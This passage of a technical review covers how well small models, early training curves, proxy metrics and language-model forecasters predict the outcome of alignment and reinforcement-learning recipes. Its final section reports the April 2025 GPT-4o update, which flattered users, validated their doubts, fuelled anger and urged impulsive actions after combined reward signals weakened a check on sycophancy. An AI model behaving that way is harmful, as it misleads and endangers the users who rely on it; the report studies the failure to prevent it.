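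Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They found that the predictions of small and large language models were generally highly correlated across different choices of training data, though changing the data didn't affect both in exactly the same way.

### Learning rates that change the ranking

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every data collection at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues object that real teams tune the large model's settings to suit their chosen data. They therefore tuned the large models separately for each data recipe in their pretraining experiments, which covered 23 recipes and more than 20,000 training runs.

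At the usual learning rates, the recipe rankings from three kinds of small model, with 70 to 125 million parameters, had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the rankings from tuned large models. At much smaller learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three. The researchers recommend a rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. They also found that if a team ranks recipes with standard proxies and trains only the top few in full, the best of those could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe available.

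A single training step shows why the learning rate can change the ranking. If η is the learning rate, one step on a dataset changes the validation loss by about

−η × g + (η² / 2) × c

where g measures how well the dataset's gradient agrees with the validation gradient, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. The first term is the same quantity that gradient-based data selection uses. The table gives the change in loss for two hypothetical datasets, and a larger fall is better.

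| Dataset | g | c | Change at η = 0.01 | Change at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | −0.0096 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | −0.0079 | −0.07 |

Dataset A does better at the small rate because the curvature term is negligible there. At the larger rate, A's steep curvature cancels much of its gain, and B does better. Wang, Wu and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which one was better, both in validation loss and on benchmarks.

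This argument explains why rankings change, but not why the smallest rate should give the right one. If each dataset in the table were given its own best learning rate, B would win clearly, with a fall of 0.16 against 0.06. The case for small rates depends on the experiments. Across the 23 recipes, a small model's loss at a tiny rate correlated strongly with the best loss the same model could reach after tuning. Rankings at tiny rates also barely changed with model size. The researchers proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough and the rate small enough.

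Their experiments all used a single pass over the data, and they name repeated passes as an open problem. This limits how far their results apply to alignment training, since SFT often repeats its data. But the underlying difficulty clearly exists there too. In the *Tulu 3* experiment described earlier, two preference mixtures swapped ranks when the learning rate changed.

### How much tuning a small model needs

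In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) also blame the settings, but they propose tuning small models much more thoroughly. They pretrained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of settings, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and checked it on models of up to 268 million parameters.

| Combinations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
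|---|---|
| 4 | No visible pattern |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but poor at predicting larger models |
| 256 | Accurate |

Other choices that researchers have argued about, such as which parameters to count, made much less difference. Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A 73% chance of finding at least one such combination therefore takes 16 random tries on the smaller model and 4 on the larger one.

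A search this wide is practical only because the models are tiny. If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. At that rate, 256 runs at each of the four smallest sizes would together use about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

Lourie and colleagues tried the method on an old question about transformers, the standard design for language models. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range, and designers can put them before or after the main computation in each block. The field took years to settle on putting them before. That design also did better in the small experiments, where it was easier to tune and had lower loss. Extending the curves to larger sizes was less helpful, because the result depended on an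 assumption about limiting loss. The other design appeared to win eventually if each had its own limit, but not if they shared one. The researchers conclude that a scaling law is most trustworthy near the model sizes used to fit it. Their test would be more convincing if they hadn't known the answer beforehand.

They also limit their claim to choices about the model. When the pretraining data stays fixed, models with equal loss have about equal abilities, so a team can compare designs by loss alone. This no longer holds when the data changes. Most decisions in alignment training change the data, so thorough tuning alone won't make loss a safe guide for them.

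After picking a recipe, a team still has to choose settings for the large model. In pretraining, some methods define the settings so that their best values stay the same as the model grows, and others fit a curve to the best values at several small sizes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many such methods work because large models perform well across a wide range of settings, but the 70-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* was sensitive to its learning rate in preference training.

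### What very small models can still rank

A model with 4 million parameters can answer almost no benchmark questions, so its accuracy contains little information. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead have the small model read a solution written by a person or a stronger model, and they record how well the small model predicts each next token. This requires a single forward pass and no text generation.

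The researchers combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 possible scores. The best one for ranking the *DataDecide* collections was

sum of (frequency × hit) / sum of frequency

where a hit is 1 if the correct next token was among the model's five most likely choices and 0 otherwise. The frequency is how common that token is, so common tokens count for more. With this score, the smallest models ranked over 85% of pairs correctly at about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to do as well.

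With 25 collections, a result this good is very unlikely to be luck. It is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers picked the best of 80 scores using the same collections on which they report its result. The target was again a set of fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

Patel and colleagues also compared finished models, which is closer to alignment training. They took 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six kinds of alignment training, and tried to predict how they would rank on six hard benchmarks. Loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results. One of the 80 scores reached 0.54, and a weighted combination of all 80 reached 0.81. The researchers fitted the combination on four benchmarks using 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks using all 18, so most of the models in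 the test had already been used in the fitting.

The best single score here gave more weight to rare tokens, the opposite of what worked for the text collections. No score was best everywhere, so a team needs some results from its own kind of task to choose one. Models ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters are also much easier to rank than ten recipes applied to the same model.

### Dividing an annotation budget

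The most encouraging result from alignment training itself concerns how to divide a fixed budget of annotated examples between SFT and DPO or GRPO. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested five splits, from no SFT to only SFT, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. It used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and repeated part of the work with Qwen 3 and with a 14-billion-parameter model. The tasks were school mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness.

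They looked for all the splits that come close to the best, instead of the single best one. A split counts as near-optimal if its score is at least (1 − ε) times the best score for that model and budget, where ε is the tolerance. Transfer is then

number of splits near-optimal at both sizes / number near-optimal at the small size

The hypothetical scores below show why this can work when the best split itself doesn't transfer.

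| Share of examples used for SFT | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 31 | 36 | 37 | 33 |
| Large model | 60 | 73 | 78 | 76 | 70 |

The best split is 75% for the small model and 50% for the large one. But with a tolerance of 5%, both splits are near-optimal at both sizes, so the transfer is 100%.

The single best split transferred inconsistently to larger models, especially for Qwen 2.5. With DPO, near-optimal splits transferred much more reliably, and GRPO gave similar but noisier results. The researchers then found the near-optimal range on the smallest model and tested its midpoint on the larger ones. The midpoint was near-optimal in 94.3% of cases at a tolerance of 5%, and in 97.1% at 10%.

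At a tolerance of 10%, the near-optimal range covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks. A random split would therefore often be near-optimal too, so these percentages need a baseline. For three settings, the researchers compared the splits that were near-optimal on the small model with a fixed half-and-half split. The table shows how often each was near-optimal on the larger models.

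| Setting | Tolerance | Splits from the small model | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The small model is worth the compute at the stricter tolerance. Five runs with a 1-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU-minutes, the same as one run with an 8-billion-parameter model.

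Near-optimal splits transferred well partly because larger models usually had wider near-optimal ranges, which are easier to hit. To check this, the researchers replaced the percentage with a fixed number of points, based on the smallest model's best score. In three of four settings, near-optimal splits still transferred better than the single best one. In the fourth, Llama on mathematics, the largest model had only one acceptable split, but that split was also the best at the smaller sizes.

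The 5% tolerance is also large compared with the differences that developers debate. For a model with a best score of 78, it is 3.9 points, more than twice the spread among the fourteen preference mixtures that *Tulu 3* tested. The procedure can help a team avoid a bad split, but the experiment doesn't show that results from a small model can be used to choose between two good ones. Most configurations had only one run, and all the training used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. For each task, the training data closely resembled the test, which makes results more predictable than with a general-purpose mixture.

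### Results that reverse with size

Alignment training can affect small and large models in opposite ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to Anthropic models of several sizes and tested them on seven ordinary language benchmarks. The small models got worse, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about the same when it did. RLHF also helped larger models more on a test of truthfulness.

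Even this simple comparison of recipes, with and without RLHF, came out differently on small models than on large ones. A team that tested only small models might have rejected RLHF or spent months on a remedy that its large model didn't need. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

Model size only partly explains whether alignment training reduces ability. Bai and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which used an even larger model, mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning to prevent a loss of ability. Small models don't always lose ability either. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained models with 1.5 billion parameters using SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Their average scores on three general benchmarks stayed within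 0.3 points of the 59.3 scored before this training. The training was short and narrow, so it is a milder test than full RLHF.

The same study contains the clearest reversal in the ranking of algorithms. It compares algorithms for training Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, with identical data and settings. KTO, like IPO, is related to DPO, and SimPO is a version of DPO that needs no reference model and adjusts for response length. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at three of the sizes.

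| Algorithm | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

These figures give a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two smaller sizes, but −0.90 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Only one of the ten pairs has the same order at 1.5 billion parameters as at 7 billion. A team that relied on the 1.5-billion-parameter results would have chosen SFT for the large model, with a regret of 9.4 points.

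More runs on the small model wouldn't have made its ranking match the large model's. The study compared DPO with 19 other preference algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the five algorithms discussed above.

The reversal may reflect how models format their answers more than how well they solve problems. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, a looser rule for finding the answer would raise SFT's score by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9. SimPO's advantage would nearly disappear, leaving the two about half a point apart.

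The experiment has other limitations. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA and the smaller ones in the table didn't, although there was almost no difference between LoRA and full training in a check at 3 billion parameters. A software bug gave every seed the same data order, and the researcher didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing it, so those results are in effect single runs. All the algorithms shared one learning rate, and the pretraining experiments show how much that can distort a comparison. SimPO might have ranked differently at either size with its own settings.

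The two studies of alignment training are compatible. Moving a few thousand examples from DPO to SFT changes the recipe gradually, so similar splits give similar results, and slightly misjudging the best split does little harm. The five algorithms don't lie on a gradual scale like this, so a mistake in ranking them can lead to choosing the worst one.

### One model family as a stand-in for another

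A proxy model of the right size can also fail if it comes from a different family. Much research on RLVR has used Alibaba's Qwen models, which are open, convenient and good at mathematics. Shao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that results from these models can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

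*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often improved little or got worse with the same trick, and that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen and MATH-500 could have seen a 20-point gain from a reward that taught the model nothing.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they push each response up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the rule in GRPO that keeps each step small. Suppose clipping stops updates to a token once its probability has changed by 20% of its starting value. A token at 10% can then rise to about 12% or fall to about 8%. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible, so only the lower limit of 72% has any effect. Clipping therefore limits decreases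 in the probability of likely tokens more than increases, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write out its reasoning in the style of program code, which helps it with mathematics.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly helped the model recall answers. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), that paper also tested newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards led to lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved with incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models didn't. However, Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than the older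 Qwen model.

A third explanation is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the support for this explanation comes from findings that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the cause is still unsettled.

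Low starting scores also exaggerated the gains. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, found that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. If the two experiments had the same starting score, random rewards raised it only 2 points more than the prompt did, and correct rewards about 10 points more. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the gains from better prompting.

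Shao and colleagues advise testing any new method on several model families. A team that will train only a Qwen model can reasonably run its small experiments on Qwen, but it still needs a benchmark newer than the model and a well-prompted baseline. A run with random rewards would also help, because if a proposed reward scores only slightly better, most of its apparent gain comes from the model rather than the reward.

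## Does the start of a reinforcement learning run predict its end?

If a team doubts that a small model or another model family can stand in for its own, it can start the full-size run and stop early if the prospects look poor. This could save the most compute in reinforcement learning, which took about 84% of the GPU-hours in both earlier examples, Olmo 3 and CantoneseLLM v2. Predictions made before reinforcement learning begins have to rely on the SFT checkpoint, but once the run starts, the team can also use its reward curve.

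Stopping runs early saves a limited amount of compute. A team that runs ten recipes to the 20% mark and completes only the highest-scoring one uses as much compute as 2.8 complete runs. By the expected-gain formula given earlier, this beats completing two or three recipes picked at random only if the correlation between scores at the 20% mark and final scores is at least about 0.5.

### A law for reward curves

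Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reward grows with compute. Their measure was the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set, with 16 answers to each problem every 100 steps. If C is the compute that a run has used so far, they propose that its reward follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

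R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

- R₀ is the reward at the start of the run.
- A is the ceiling, which the reward approaches but never reaches.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B is an exponent that sets how steep the climb is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times as much if B is 1 and 9 times as much if B is 2.

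In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. They had similar success with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

The predicted ceiling depended on which curve was fitted. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be A − D/C^B with D a constant. Fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. The sigmoid gave 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. When both fits started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74 and the sigmoid's did not change.

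The main test was easier than it sounds, though. By the fitted values, the run had made 93% of its gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. If it started at a reward of 0.2, the second half added about 2 points, so a forecast of no further change would have been nearly as good. The Scout test was harder, since the same calculation gives a gain of about 4 points after the fit ended. Both fits used at least a third of the run, so stopping where the fit ended would save at most two thirds of the compute.

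### Recipes that left the curve

Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, combines techniques that other groups had published. ScaleRL and a recipe based on one from the company MiniMax followed their extrapolated curves. However, a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers' starting recipe did so after about 3,500. Runs with another algorithm, GSPO, sometimes diverged partway through, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't fix the problem.

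The sigmoid can only rise, so it can't describe a collapse, whatever values its four parameters take. It works for recipes that stay stable, but a good early fit doesn't guarantee that a recipe will stay stable. The share of the model's answers cut off at the length limit was a useful warning sign outside the reward curve. Training usually became unstable when that share reached 10% to 15%. In the ScaleRL runs with the 8-billion-parameter model, it mostly stayed below 5%.

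Most of the fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass over the training problems. During this period the reward climbs quickly, almost in a straight line, and less stable recipes often level off too soon. Including these hours in the fit made almost no difference for the stable 100,000-hour run, where they were only 1.5% of the total. But an entire RLVR run in CantoneseLLM v2 took 1,223 GPU-hours, on different hardware, so a team with a similar budget would finish training before the point where these fits begin.

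Even a correct forecast of reward may not predict the quality the team wants, because reward can rise while true quality falls. Khatri and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which small-batch runs kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

### When the early leader loses

Two recipes' curves can cross because recipes differ both in their ceilings and in how quickly they approach them. If only the ceilings differed, the leader at any point would also win at the end. As an example of curves that cross, suppose two recipes start at R₀ = 0.2. Recipe P has A = 0.50, C_mid = 1,000 and B = 1.5, and recipe Q has A = 0.61, C_mid = 4,000 and B = 1.

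| GPU-hours | Reward with P | Reward with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A team that kept the leader at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose P and have a regret of 8 points by 50,000 GPU-hours. The curves cross at about 9,700 GPU-hours.

The rate of improvement gives an earlier clue. Between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, Q gains 0.068 and P gains 0.045. If the team drew a straight line through each pair of scores against the logarithm of compute, it would correctly expect Q to overtake P, but its estimate of when, about 25,000 GPU-hours, would be too late because P is already levelling off.

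Khatri and colleagues found real crossings of this kind. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. If both runs started at 0.2, the fitted curves would put the run with the shorter limit ahead, 0.49 to 0.26, at 4,000 GPU-hours, about the length of most of the researchers' early comparisons. The run with the longer limit would take the lead at about 40,000 GPU-hours.

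Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, and the researchers treat ceilings within 0.02 of each other as equal. But if the longer limit's ceiling were 0.02 lower, the crossing would move from 40,000 to about 63,000 GPU-hours, and a team with a budget of 50,000 GPU-hours would do better with the shorter limit.

The effect of one ingredient also depends on the rest of the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept it because it helped Scout.

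### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate early

When C is much smaller than C_mid, the sigmoid is almost the same as

R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

Early in a run, the effects of a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out. With R₀ = 0.2 and B = 1, a run with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours has a reward of 0.227 after 1,000 GPU-hours. A run with a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 20,000 has a reward of 0.229. Sampling error can be 0.003 in a test with 16,000 answers, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two runs. After 100,000 GPU-hours, their rewards are 0.47 and 0.70.

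Data from around the midpoint is of limited help. The curve there is nearly straight against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of B × (A − R₀)/4, so a large B with a low ceiling A looks much like a smaller B with a higher ceiling. A fit can distinguish them only once the curve starts to bend towards its ceiling.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. For the mathematics run, the best fit on MATH-500 had a ceiling of 1.0, the highest value allowed. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling was also 1.0, and the midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 0.49 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.38 when they measured it in training steps. Khatri and colleagues considered only ceilings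 between 0.45 and 0.80, so their procedure couldn't have returned a ceiling of 1.0, however little data it had.

A simpler option leaves out the ceiling. The log-linear law is

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

where b is the gain for each unit of log compute and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. It must fail eventually, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but it may hold for as long as a team intends to train. Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by continuing both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute used for the fits.

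The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The mixed run levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted it better on MATH-500, AIME and the planning test ACPBench, as well as on average. Predictions from either law were generally reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

A better fit to the early steps didn't reliably indicate a better prediction of the later ones. On ACPBench, the log-linear law fitted the first 200 steps of the mixed run slightly better than the other law, with an R-squared of 0.934 against 0.926, but predicted the later steps worse. Cheng and colleagues also proved that both laws approximate the same simplified model of reinforcement learning over a short range of compute, which explains why both fit well and why neither is safe to extend far.

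A team can fit both a sigmoid and a log-linear law and treat the gap between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. For the mixed run on AIME 2024, the published coefficients give 44.0% with the sigmoid and 44.9% with the log-linear law at 4,000 GPU-hours. At 8,000 GPU-hours, they give 45.7% and 51.5%. With a gap of 5.8 points, a predicted difference of a point or two between recipes would mean little.

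### Extrapolating the model instead of its score

Some researchers try to predict the later model itself, which they can then test on any benchmark. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with logits, the numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Given checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, the logits at a later step t are approximately

logits at t₀ + [(t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)] × (logits at t₁ − logits at t₀)

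To imitate step 400 from checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, for example, a team would triple the change between them.

The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% across four benchmarks and did better on all four than the model from actual training, which averaged 44.8%. Extrapolation is an attractive way to improve a model, but it overestimated the run's average score by about 2 points. It would work for comparing recipes only if the error were similar for all of them, which these results don't test.

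*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes each weight matrix mainly along a single stable pattern, so early checkpoints indicate what later ones will look like. These predictions are much less accurate when they use only the very start of the run. In a test on a simple poker game, full training reached a score of 65%. Extrapolating from the first 60% of training gave a score of 64%, while the first 40% gave 59% and the first 10% gave 12%.

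### Language models as forecasters

Experienced researchers judge an unfinished run by its settings and code as well as its curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 public training runs, with 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individuals and groups had shared online. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's configuration, description and code, and predicts the curve at eight later points.

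Losses and rewards have different scales, so the researchers compare each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the last observed value. The skill score is

skill = 1 − geometric mean of (forecast's error / error from repeating the last value)

They take the mean within each group of runs and then across groups. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything worse has a negative skill. If a forecaster's error is 20% of the error from repeating the last value on one run and 80% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the skill is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

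| Curves | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, pretraining and fine-tuning together | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Loss, fine-tuning alone | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared online, mixed | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, a language model adds little to a good curve fitter that is given no information about the experiment. Reward curves are harder for all forecasters because the noise can be as large as the trend in the first 20% of a run. Claude Opus 5 had the top score on reward curves, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.35. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reward curves, so a model that forecasts losses well may not forecast rewards well.

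Reading the description and code raised Claude's skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43 but hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The low figure for curve fitters doesn't contradict the ScaleRL results, because the main comparison didn't include Khatri and colleagues' formula and the fitters saw 20% of each run instead of a third or a half.

Data from past runs improved predictions of loss curves. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs, its error fell by 39%. Small models that they trained on thousands of public runs predicted losses as well as the best language models did. But on the benchmark's reinforcement learning runs, these small models did worse than simply repeating the last observed value, and training them on more public runs made their predictions even worse.

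### Which runs to stop

A forecaster would be valuable even if it could only identify runs that will fail. Zhao and colleagues tested language models on this task with 100 failed runs and 200 healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned run away, the best models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, the figure was between 61% and 67%.

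In a more realistic test, each monitor tracked the runs as they progressed and was allowed to wrongly stop one healthy run in five. Apart from a limit on KL divergence, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. The KL limit caught more, but the researchers had used the same measure to label 38 of the failures. If 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, the 41% monitor would catch about four of them and stop 18 healthy ones. Khatri and colleagues found that incomplete answers were a warning sign, which suggests that teams should log more than loss and reward.

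Choosing among healthy runs is a different task because only their order matters. To test it, Zhao and colleagues replayed groups of runs that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of every run and picked which to continue. On the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning groups, the language models' forecasts were no better than continuing whichever run was ahead at that point, which is the most important result here for a team doing alignment training.

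The forecasts did help in pretraining. When only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured was continued, its final loss exceeded the best run's by, on average, less than 1% of the range between the best and worst runs. Getting as close by continuing the runs that were ahead at the time meant keeping a quarter or half of all runs, and following GPT-5.6 Sol's choices used 34% to 43% less training compute than doing so.

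Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also report good results for pretraining. They trained a small neural network on the public *DataDecide* runs to predict benchmark accuracy from the first 20% of a run. The network put competing models in the right final order 76.6% of the time. A conventional curve that converts loss into accuracy was right about 64% of the time, even with the true future loss as input.

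Zhao and colleagues trained 36 pairs of pretraining runs of a model with 124 million parameters. In each pair, one run had a code change that froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150 onwards. The change took effect after the first 20% of the run, so the visible part of the curves showed no trace of it. Predicting that the run in the lead would stay ahead was right for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had read a description of the change, were right for all 36.

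But every pair tests the same change, freezing the embeddings. A forecaster that predicts this will raise the final loss gets all 36 right, so the result is closer to one correct answer than to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted the size of the effect well, estimating that the loss would rise by 0.098 when it actually rose by 0.116. On another 33 pairs, which differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of training, Claude was right 73% of the time.

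### Predictions from a description alone

A team might skip the partial run if a description can be more informative than the start of a curve. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two research ideas had worked better in a published comparison. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and able to search earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, the models of the time did about as well as guessing, although the strict scoring counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

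On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. Using the best expert on each topic raised the experts' accuracy to 60%. On unpublished ideas, which the system couldn't have seen during training, it was right 63.6% of the time.

Published ideas also differ from each other more than the recipes on a typical shortlist do, and a short description may be no help in deciding whether 20% or 30% of a dataset should be code. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger ones at this kind of prediction, which would make it practical to screen hundreds of ideas. The paper doesn't measure whether this screening helps researchers choose better.

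## Do the usual proxies catch unwanted changes in behaviour?

The proxies in the earlier sections predict scores a team wants to raise, such as accuracy in mathematics or the share of users who prefer a response. A training recipe can raise those scores while making the model flatter its users, hide its uncertainty or give dangerous advice. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that looked good on nearly every measure its developer used.

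### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

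OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This update included changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

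Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest response 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three new signals favours the flattering one by 0.4. The honest response still leads by 0.6 if any one signal is added, but trails by 0.2 if all three are. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the honest response by 20 with one new signal and by 0.37 with all three.

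Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new model, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

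A larger user trial would probably not have helped. More participants reduce noise, but OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, so some of the approval the trial measured was approval of sycophancy. The trial was also a poor check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of judgment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

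OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

These changes would probably catch another sycophantic update, but only after the company had trained it. A team choosing among recipes would like to detect the problem from the data before training.

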